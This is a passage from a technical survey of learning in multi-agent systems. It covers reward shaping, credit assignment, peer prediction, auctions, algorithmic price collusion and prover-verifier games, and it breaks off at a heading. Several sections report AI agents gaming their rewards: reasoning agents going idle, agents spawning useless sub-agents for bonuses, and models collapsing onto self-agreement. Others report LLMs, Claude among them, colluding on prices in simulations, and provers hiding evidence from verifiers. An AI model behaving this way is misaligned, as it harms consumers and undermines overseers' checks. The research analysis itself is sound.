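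Other learning rules select equilibria by different criteria. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies agents that explore more when they are doing badly. The outcomes that last longest are therefore approximate equilibria in which the worst-off agent does as well as possible. With a shared reward, this criterion picks the best equilibrium. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) considers large populations choosing between the equilibrium with the highest payoff and the one with the best worst case. When these differ, a single threshold in the learners' attitude to risk determines which they select. A developer therefore needs a result showing which equilibrium the learning rule in use selects, and an estimate of how long selection takes.

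### Reward shaping with several agents

Developers often add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. A careless bonus can distort behaviour. For example, an agent that earns something whenever it approaches a goal may walk back and forth to collect it repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) for how promising it is. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

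γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When these discounted payments are added up over an episode, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(*start*) remains. The bonus thus changes the total for every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this argument to several learning agents. Shaping does not change how much an agent gains or loses by deviating, so the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. The agents may still learn a different equilibrium, because shaping changes what they try first.

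Shaping has the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. Suppose two Q-learners in the climbing game always choose the action with the highest estimate. If both start with an estimate of 40 for *a* and 0 for the others, they choose *a*, receive 11, and keep choosing it as the estimate falls towards 11. If both start with 40 for *b* and 0 for the others, they keep choosing *b* and receive only 7.

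A designer can use shaping to suggest a convention without creating new equilibria. Extra rewards that change the equilibria do not offer that guarantee. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, for example, used shaping in a robot football exercise to encourage players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles. But a poor hint can lead agents to an inferior convention as readily as a good hint leads them to the best one.

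### One score for many agents

Even a team that is moving towards the right equilibrium may learn slowly, because it is hard to tell from a shared score what each member contributed. Suppose 100 agents each independently complete their own task half the time, and the team's score is the number of tasks completed. An agent adds 1 to the score by completing its task, but the total from the other 99 varies with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need about 200 successes and 200 failures to estimate the effect of its own work with a standard error of half a point.

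A shared reward also penalises an agent when its teammates fail, even if it works well, and rewards an agent that does nothing when they succeed. Working out how much each agent or action contributed is called credit assignment. Matignon and colleagues say that a good individual reward should increase only when the team's reward does, and should depend more on the agent's own actions than on everyone else's.

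A difference reward has the first property and often improves the second. It equals the team's score minus the score the team would have had if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The agent's choice does not affect the subtracted score, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. In the 100-agent example, the variation from the other agents cancels completely.

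Shapley credit, which comes from the theory of how coalitions divide their earnings, is the amount an agent adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join. The two methods can assign very different credit. For example, suppose two equally skilled solvers, A and B, and a checker, C, work on 100 problems. Either solver alone gets 60 right, and the two together still get 60 because they solve the same ones. The checker gets none right alone, but raises the total to 90 when working with either solver or both.

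| | Solver A | Solver B | Checker C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley credit | 35 | 35 | 20 | 90 |

The difference reward gives each solver nothing, because the other would make up for its absence. If A stopped working, B's difference reward would rise to 90. Shapley credit averages what an agent adds over the six orders in which the three agents could join the team. A adds 60 in the two orders where it comes first, 90 in the one where it follows C alone, and nothing in the three where B is already present, so its share is (60 + 60 + 90)/6 = 35. The shares always add up to the team's score, but calculating them requires the score of every subset of agents. Three agents have 8 subsets, and 20 agents have more than a million.

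Shapley credit is also less closely tied to the team's interest than the difference reward, because an agent can raise its credit while lowering the team's score. Suppose A changes its methods so that it gets 90 right alone, but every team that includes it gets 9 fewer right because the others find its work harder to use. The full team's score falls from 90 to 81, yet A's Shapley credit rises from 35 to 39. Its difference reward falls from 0 to −9, which discourages the change.

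Neither kind of credit fixes relative overgeneralisation. If the climbing game's row player receives a difference reward with *c* as the default action, its averages against a random partner all fall by 1.67, to −8, −7.33 and 0, so *c* still looks best.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Language-model teams often receive only a final reward, based for example on whether their answer is correct. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the team attempts each question several times. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward across those attempts from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

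Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a two-agent system called ReMA, in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank responses or just summarised what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. As training went on, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

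The test scores barely reflected this change. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the system scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. An instruction to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent's influence remained below its untrained level. If the idle agent's job had been to check the other's work, a developer watching only the team's score could have missed that the checking had stopped.

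Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula. ReMA divides each turn's learning signal by the total number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two continuations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six. The choice that led to the shorter one receives a learning signal three times as strong. A blank or a summary tends to end the work sooner, and attempts with lazy behaviour took fewer turns early in training.

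The paper's diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. It also says that short attempts are penalised less than long ones when both fail, but its formula implies the opposite. Dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger, so the bias favours short attempts only when they score above average.

The researchers removed the division and made two additions. One gives each step credit for its influence on the next, averaged over similar steps in different attempts to imitate Shapley credit at lower cost. The other lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, with a reward when this makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new system averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. They also removed each change in turn and tested the result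 on four of the benchmarks, with these averages:

| System | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.2% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |
| New system | 50.0% |
| New system, with division by turns restored | 45.0% |
| New system, without credit for influence | 43.6% |
| New system, without restarts | 47.2% |

Without either the corrected formula or the influence credit, the two agents did worse than a single agent. But two of these benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so small differences on them mean little.

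### Unstable training across agents

GRPO can also fail when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question and seven succeed, but the search agent takes part only in the one that fails. The average reward is 0.875, so the search agent's only signal is strongly negative, at 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, showed that the mean squared size of an agent's updates is roughly proportional to

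(σ*ₖ*² + (μ*ₖ* − μ)²)/σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, and μ*ₖ* and σ*ₖ* are those for the steps in which agent *k* is active. In the search example, this factor is 7. Feng and colleagues instead normalise each agent's rewards by its own mean and standard deviation, which brings the factor to 1 whenever the agent's rewards vary. In the example they don't vary, so the search agent receives no push in either direction.

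They tested this on a question-answering team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or have an answer agent respond. When each agent was a separately trained 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO led the team to stop searching altogether. The team averaged 28.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for a single agent. With separate normalisation, the team scored 43.8%.

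Feng and colleagues report that the method improves performance on search tasks by 15.2%, the relative gain averaged over four configurations. About three quarters of that improvement comes from the team that had stopped searching, and the gain across the other three averages about 5%. The method's main demonstrated benefit on these tasks is therefore preventing a serious failure.

### When agents are paid for contributing

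Agents given individual credit may learn to raise it without helping the team. Zhang and colleagues' influence measure, for example, depends on how strongly one step affects the next, so a confident but wrong instruction can have as much influence as a useful one. The reward for correct final answers counteracts this only if it outweighs the credit for influence.

Agents can also earn credit for the style of their reasoning. In *MAESTRO*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose among other agents' answers and justify its choice. They argue that a single reward for the choice and the justification gives undue credit to length and particular phrasings, and penalises concise reasoning. Training the two parts separately raised accuracy on one mathematics benchmark from 61.3% to 62.9%. Rewards for organising work carry a similar risk. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based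 Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) warns that an agent with a bonus for working in parallel may create useless sub-agents to collect it.

Even with records of the text, actions and outcomes of past work, a developer may be unable to tell whether an action helped or hurt, as Zhang (2026) proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Suppose an agent uses a tool in half its tasks, depending on a condition that the record omits, and the team always succeeds. At least two explanations fit the same records. The tool may have been essential whenever the agent used it and would have made no difference in the other tasks, in which case its average effect on the success rate is +1/2. Or it may have been unnecessary when the agent used it and would have caused failure in the other tasks, in which case its average effect is −1/2.

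A developer can resolve this by restoring the exact situation that preceded the action, then running the task both with the action and with an alternative. Feeding the same text back into the model is not enough, because the model's internal state and the outside environment may differ. Restoring the situation exactly may be impossible if the agent has already sent messages or changed live systems.

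## Truth-telling rewards, auctions and prices under learning agents

Rerunning a task from the same point shows what an action contributed only if somebody can judge the result. When nobody can check the answers, a designer can reward agents for how their reports compare with one another's, an approach called peer prediction. It works in theory because two honest agents who examine the same case should agree more often than they would by chance. But agents can also agree without examining anything, and an agent that has learned to do this may have no reason to stop. Learning programs that bid in auctions or set prices can get stuck in similar ways.

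### Paying agents to agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a private signal about every task, such as an impression that an answer is right (1) or wrong (0), and each submits a report. A designer who simply paid them for matching reports would also pay them for always reporting 1. The Correlated Agreement mechanism corrects for this by subtracting matches between reports on different tasks. In the version that Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) analyse in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Alice's payment in round *t* is

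*m*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) − *m*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is Alice's report, *y* is Bob's, and *m* is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. Bob's payment follows the same rule with the roles swapped.

If the two signals are equally likely and Alice's matches Bob's 80% of the time, honest reports match on the same task with probability 0.8 and across tasks with probability 0.5. Each agent therefore earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 a round on average. If both always report 1, their reports always match, both on the same task and across tasks, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives Alice's average payment.

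| | Bob reports his signal | Bob reports the opposite | Bob always reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reports her signal | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Alice reports the opposite | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Alice always reports 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feng, Yu and Chen show that the mechanism has three kinds of equilibrium when agents keep the same strategy throughout: both agents report honestly, both reverse their signals, or both ignore their signals. The second kind is harmless if the designer knows which answer should be more common, because the designer can then undo the reversal. In the third kind, the reports contain no information.

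That third equilibrium differs from the one in which both hunters hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3, whereas Alice's reward stays the same if she becomes honest while Bob always reports 1. She therefore has no incentive to return to the truth. If Bob reports his signal one time in ten and 1 otherwise, honesty gains her 0.03 a round, which is a very weak incentive.

The incentive to be honest weakens as agents become less honest. Suppose each agent is honest with probability *p*, otherwise reports 1, and learns by small gradient steps on a softmax policy, the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities. When *p* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *p*³. One factor of *p* comes from the partner's honesty and the other two from the softmax, which makes the probabilities of rarely chosen actions change slowly. Agents that start at 1% honesty therefore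 take about 100 times as long to escape the habit of reporting 1 as agents that start at 10%.

### What no regret leaves open

Two agents that always report 1 have no regret under this mechanism, because every alternative would have earned the same. Feng, Yu and Chen proved that changing the payment rule cannot guarantee honesty if payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds. For any such mechanism, there are no-regret learning rules for Alice and Bob that never converge to honesty, even if mutual reversal counts as honest.

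In the proof, the agents ignore their real signals and invent others at random, with the same frequencies of 0 and 1. Each then uses a no-regret rule to choose among four options: report the invented signal, reverse it, always report 1 or always report 0. They commit to their reports for a block of rounds at a time, so neither reacts to the other within a block. The no-regret rule leaves Alice with little regret about how she used her invented signals. She also has little regret about ignoring her real ones, because Bob's reports have no connection with them, and using them would have paid her the same on average as using the invented ones in the same way. The argument works for any payment formula because payments depend only on the reports.

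Agents trained in practice are unlikely to follow this particular procedure. But the theorem means that a developer cannot cite a no-regret guarantee as evidence of honesty without saying more about the learning rule.

Feng, Yu and Chen also identify learning rules that lead to honesty. Their reward-based learners keep a running total of what each of the four options would have earned, and a fixed function converts these totals into the probability of choosing each option. The function must apply the same way to every option, give higher probabilities to higher totals, and give an option a probability close to one once its lead is large. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets these conditions.

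Two features of the payment rule explain why these learners don't settle on constant reporting. First, always reporting 1 gains a point when Bob's report changes from 0 to 1 and loses a point when it changes back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always reporting 0. Second, honesty and reversal earn exactly opposite amounts in every round, so only honesty or reversal can build up a large lead. If Alice is honest while Bob reverses his signals, both lose until one of them changes. Once they match, both gain 0.3 a round in the example above, which makes them more likely to continue. They end up both honest or both reversing with probability one.

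The result depends heavily on the options being treated alike. A reward-based learner chooses every option equally often when its totals are equal across options, so it keeps trying honesty, but a neural network that has learned to give constant reports may almost never try it. The result also requires binary signals and learners that know what their unchosen options would have earned.

The evidence for the positive result is a proof, which Feng, Yu and Chen repaired after a reader found a gap. They added the condition that departures from the leading option become rare quickly enough. Their simulations do not test the theorem, because the code drew signals from a distribution outside the theorem's assumptions and counted agents as converged even when they had settled on constant reports.

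### Language models that learn to agree with themselves

Several methods for training language models without answer keys reward agreement but leave out the subtraction. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first this worked nearly as well as training on correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on unseen problems. But on one large set of competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

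This is equivalent to Alice and Bob always reporting 1. It earns the maximum agreement reward, but would earn zero if the designer subtracted agreement between answers to different questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This preserves the early gains but requires some of the checking that the method was meant to avoid.

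The same reward can produce different outcomes in different models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used majority voting as the reward on 1,024 problems, and only models specialised in mathematics improved. A general 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions improved temporarily, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model of similar size on worked reasoning before applying the reward. This time the model improved, and it improved more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect.

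*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how a model's starting probabilities for the answers to a single question affect whether it collapses onto one of them. In the paper's simplest model, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength *c* pulls the model towards giving all *n* answers equally often. With ten possible answers, the model always collapses when *c* is below 0.1 and never does when *c* is above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the others are equally likely, *c* must exceed 0.18 to prevent collapse. If it starts at 40%, *c* must exceed 0.27, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training, before one answer has a large lead.

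Below the lower threshold, the answer that led at the start almost always wins, even if it is wrong. Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot reverse their ranking, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot make it win. Hwang and Hwang saw the resulting trade-off on a set of mathematics problems, where a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made at least one correct answer in 32 attempts more likely, but made a correct answer on a single attempt less likely.

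These are two different collapses. In one, a model gives the same answer to every question, and subtracting agreement across questions removes the reward for doing so. In the other, it becomes certain of its own majority answer to each question, and subtraction doesn't help when the majority is wrong. Peer prediction defines honesty as reporting what one believes, so it rewards two copies of a model that share a misconception for faithfully reporting their matching signals.

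Shared errors are therefore the main concern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) makes a similar point about training as a whole. It argues that the success of majority-vote rewards depends on whether their errors have a common component across a batch of questions, since unrelated errors tend to cancel when updates are averaged. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to reduce the dependence by using answers to a rephrased version of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable during training, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

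### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free-form answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The second participant's score is

log *P*(*target* | *source*) − log *P*(*target*),

where the source is the answer being scored and the target is the answer being predicted. If reading the source raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log 2.5, or about 0.92. A source that tells the expert nothing about the target earns zero. When all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more.

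To test this as a training signal, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, with a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

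The experiment shows that the scores can pick out better answers, but it does not show that learners would reach the honest equilibrium together. The pairs came from a fixed collection of answers, so participants did not adapt to one another during training. Also, three of the four copies that supplied the answers were not instructed to deceive.

The number of deceivers matters because similar lies help to predict one another. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher in most of these cases. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so misleading answers damage its predictions more. The choice of expert also had a large effect elsewhere. In one comparison,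 the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer would have to validate the expert on questions with known answers, without knowing whether the result carries over to questions without them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, claim that learners converge to honesty. Several models judge whether an answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the mechanism counts the four combinations of verdicts in a two-by-two table and calculates its determinant, the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It does this for two batches of tasks and multiplies the two determinants. If both judges call the same two answers correct and the same two incorrect in each batch, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the reward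 is 16.

Chen and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. But if one judge always answers "correct", half of its table is empty, so the determinant is zero and the other judge gets no reward whatever it reports. If one judge reverses every verdict, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Honesty is therefore dominant only in the sense that no other strategy does better, and the equilibria with constant and reversed reports remain. The proof that the final policies converge excludes these equilibria by assuming that every agent starts near an honest policy and stays there. It therefore supports the claim that honest judges will stay honest, but leaves open whether other judges would become honest.

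In experiments with three 7-billion-parameter judges, ten rounds of this game raised the accuracy of their majority vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 70.7%, against 60.0% for the best alternative method. The judges' individual accuracies started between 42% and 63% and finished within one point of one another. The game usefully combined the judges' information, but most of their initial judgements on this test were already informative. On GPQA, a harder test with four options per question, the vote's accuracy was only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

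In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a search procedure chooses the labels, so no agent can increase its reward by changing its reports. The procedure looks for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. It requires consistency because identical labels for everything would be perfectly predictable. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The labels can still reproduce the pretrained model's misconceptions.

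### Bidding agents and their owners

Learners in an auction can be indifferent in the same way as Alice facing a constant partner. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, which is why the format is a standard success of mechanism design. But a learning agent that always loses earns zero from every losing bid, so it has no reason to bid its true value.

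Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied auctions in which each owner enters a value for the item and a regret-minimising agent then bids on the owner's behalf in a long series of auctions. Their analysis and simulations show that owners in second-price auctions can gain by giving their agents a false value.

Suppose Ann values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 9. If both are truthful, Ann's agent wins and Ben earns nothing. If Ben tells his agent that the item is worth 20, the agent learns to bid above 10 and wins. Ann's agent now loses with every bid it is willing to make, so its bids can settle anywhere up to 10. If they spread evenly over that range, Ben pays 5 on average for something worth 9 to him. If Ann's agent had kept bidding 10, as in the textbook analysis, the lie would have cost Ben 1 each time.

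In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that telling one's agent the truth is the dominant strategy. The losing agent is no longer indifferent. If Ben's agent wins at a steady price of 5, Ann's agent can see that a bid of 6 would have earned it 4, so it keeps raising its bid until Ben's agent has to pay about 10. This reverses the usual ranking of the two formats, because in ordinary theory the first-price auction is the one that gives bidders a reason to bid below their true values.

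Owners can also use very small bribes to exploit agents' indifference between losing bids. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) notes that regret-minimising agents in second-price auctions do not converge to truthful bidding and bring the seller less revenue than truthful bids would. It then allows owners to pay one another depending on what their agents do. The owner with the highest value can offer the others a tiny amount for bidding zero. Losing bids earn nothing anyway, so any positive payment makes zero their agents' best choice, and the owner with the highest value wins for almost nothing.

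Owners may also replace the learning rule itself. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) designed learning rules for repeated first-price auctions that are in equilibrium with one another, meaning that no owner can raise its long-run average payoff by abandoning its rule while the others keep theirs. This holds whatever the bidders' values and after any finite period of mistakes, and bidders need to observe only the winning bid and how many of them submitted it. Convergence results for learning agents usually take the learning rule as given, so they don't show whether an owner could gain by replacing it.

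### Low bids in first-price auctions

A first-price auction can fail in a different way when agents learn only from the bids they make. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated Q-learning bidders and found that the bidders settled on lower bids in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Standard repeated-game theory suggests that collusion should be about equally difficult in both.

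Their explanation is that random exploration finds a profitable higher bid more easily in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Suppose two agents each value an item at 1 and both bid 0.2. Each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. In a second-price auction, an agent that tries any higher bid wins at a price of 0.2 and earns 0.8. In a first-price auction, it earns 1 minus its own bid, so only bids between 0.2 and 0.6 are an improvement. Once an agent has outbid its rival in the second-price auction, its payoff no longer depends on its exact bid, whereas in a first-price auction it can gain by lowering its bid again.

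*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), which summarises these experiments, reports that revealing the winning bid after each auction made the first-price format more competitive. Agents who see the winning bid can work out what other bids would have earned without trying them.

It is doubtful that this tells a seller much about real auctions. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the comparison between formats comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms spread a fixed budget across many auctions. The low bids may come from the learning algorithm rather than the auction format, since with Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimising agents it was the second-price auction that missed its intended outcome.

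### What keeps algorithmic prices high

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated firms whose Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents could not communicate, but each could condition its price on the prices in the previous round. The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain,

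Δ = (π − π*ᴺ*)/(π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*),

where π is the average profit per firm, π*ᴺ* is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and π*ᴹ* is the profit if the firms priced as one monopoly. Competition gives 0 and full collusion gives 1. If competing firms would earn 10 each, a monopoly would earn 15 per firm, and the agents earn 14, the profit gain is 0.8. Calvano and colleagues typically found gains of 0.7 to 0.9.

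Researchers disagree about why. Some think the agents have learned to punish price cuts, as human cartels do. Others think the agents have explored too little to discover that cutting prices is profitable. A small pricing game shows how each could happen.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Charge low | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

In a single round, the low price is best whatever the rival does. But if each agent remembers the last round and answers a price cut with one round of low prices, cutting the price gains 3 immediately and loses 12 in the next round, when both earn 22 instead of 34. High prices are then an equilibrium of the repeated game if agents value the next round almost as much as the present one.

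Agents without memory cannot punish each other for cutting prices, but they can also end up charging the high price. Suppose two Q-learners both charge the low price and earn 22. From earlier rounds, each still estimates that the high price earns 30, while its estimate for the low price is falling towards 22. When the low-price estimates drop below 30, both agents may switch to the high price in the same round. They then earn 34, so they keep charging it. If one later tries the low price, it earns 37. But if it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, one trial raises the low-price estimate only from 30 to 30.7, and it would take nine trials for that estimate to exceed 34. If the agents rarely explore, high prices can therefore last a long time.

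An agent that could see what the other price would have earned would not make this mistake, because it would see that the low price earned more in every round, by 3 when the rival's price was high and by 10 when the rival's price was low. High prices alone therefore do not show that agents have learned to collude in the usual sense. Researchers need experiments for which the two explanations predict different results.

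| Experiment | If agents punish price cuts | If agents explore too little |
|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for a round | The rival retaliates enough to make the cut unprofitable, then prices recover | The rival's response need not make the cut unprofitable |
| Remove the agents' memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Let agents learn what other prices would have earned | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |
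| Freeze one agent and train a new one against it | The new agent finds that cutting prices does not pay | The new agent profits by cutting prices |

Calvano and colleagues ran the first experiment. When they forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is good evidence that the agents' policies included responses that worked as punishment. However, a forced cut can put agents in situations they rarely met during training, where their responses may be arbitrary. The last experiment is a stronger test because it directly measures whether an agent could do better. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites another result that supports the punishment explanation, in which sellers set prices in turn and a finer choice of prices made collusion easier by allowing small retaliatory changes.

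There is also evidence for the other explanation. The same paper cites work from 2021 in which high prices arose without strategic intent, because the algorithms mispredicted demand and changed their prices in step. The auctions that became more competitive when bidders were told the winning bid fit this account too. So does *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, whose agents explore more when they are doing badly and therefore stay longer where all of them are doing well. Both mechanisms exist, and which one operates depends on what the agents remember and how they learn.

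Prices can stay high because agents explore too little or because they punish price cuts, and a remedy for one cause can worsen the other. Publishing every price helps agents that explore too little learn about alternatives they haven't tried, but it also helps agents that punish price cuts detect them. Hiding rivals' prices makes punishment harder but leaves inexperienced learners with less information about the alternatives. A regulator or market designer who knows only that prices are high can't tell whether to publish prices or hide them.

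Language models complicate the dispute because they can price products without first learning in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) placed such models in a repeated pricing game like that of Calvano and colleagues. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they went. More recent models have gone further. Claude, for example, arranged prices with its rivals in the simulated market Vending-Bench Arena.

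The 2024 experiments also included first-price auctions in which bidders learned after each round the lowest bid that would have won. This kind of feedback helps a Q-learner with too little experience, but the researchers reported that their findings extended to these auctions. Their analysis of the pricing agents' written reasoning found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. A model can therefore avoid cutting its price because it expects retaliation, even if no rival has ever retaliated.

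## Prover-verifier games: the same rewards with different training orders

Peer prediction is meant for cases where nobody can check the answers. But a weak system can often check an answer it could not have found, if someone shows it where to look. In a prover-verifier game, a designer trains two networks together so that a strong but untrusted prover learns to supply evidence and a weaker but trusted verifier learns to check it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game and showed that its equilibria depend on which player commits first, even when the rewards stay the same.

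### Rewards for proving and checking

The game uses questions with a yes or no answer. The verifier's reward rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's reward rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the truth. Let *x* be the question (the instance), *y* the correct answer, with 1 for yes, *z* the prover's message and *pᵥ* the verifier's probabilities. Each player minimises an average loss:

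*L*(verifier) = E[−log *pᵥ*(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

*L*(prover) = E[−log *pᵥ*(1 | *x*, *z*)]

Suppose the verifier says yes with probability 0.9. If the correct answer is yes, both players lose about 0.1. If it is no, the prover still loses 0.1 but the verifier loses 2.3. The players' interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

The designer wants the verifier to be complete and sound, two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes. Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Soundness is more demanding because it covers provers that the verifier did not train against.

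### The eight orders of commitment

A player commits by fixing its policy, and a player who commits later can respond to what came before. The prover, the verifier and the instance can come in eight orders, including those in which both players commit at the same time. For each order, Anil and colleagues asked whether the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols, assuming at least one exists.

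| Order | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, instance | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Prover sends no information |
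| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The two successful orders are those in which the verifier commits before the prover and before the instance appears. The verifier is then a Stackelberg leader and has to choose one checking rule for all instances.

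A verifier that receives the instance before committing to a strategy can choose "always answer yes" when the correct answer is yes and "always answer no" when it is no. It then gets full reward without checking anything. This is like fitting a new verifier to each labelled example, which doesn't help with a question whose answer nobody knows.

A simplified version of the game in the paper's proofs shows what happens in the other training orders. Half the questions have the answer yes, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send either a certificate or a blank when the answer is yes, but only a blank when the answer is no.

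If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept certificates and reject blanks. The prover's best response is then to send a certificate whenever it can, so the verifier makes no mistakes. Any rule that led to mistakes would leave the verifier worse off, so it does not choose one in equilibrium.

If the prover commits first, it anticipates how the verifier will interpret its messages. If it always sends a certificate when it can, the verifier will learn that a blank means no, and the prover's average loss will be 2.3 even if the verifier always leaves a 1% chance for the other answer. If the prover sends only blanks, the verifier can do no better than say yes half the time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore hides the evidence. This result depends on the logarithm, which penalises near-certain rejection heavily. A prover that maximised its average chance of a yes would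 be indifferent, because that chance is one half under either strategy.

If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends only blanks and the verifier answers yes half the time regardless of the message. The prover can't gain by sending certificates that the verifier ignores, and the verifier can't gain by checking messages that are always blank. As with Alice and Bob when both always report 1, neither player can restore communication alone.

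### What gradient training does

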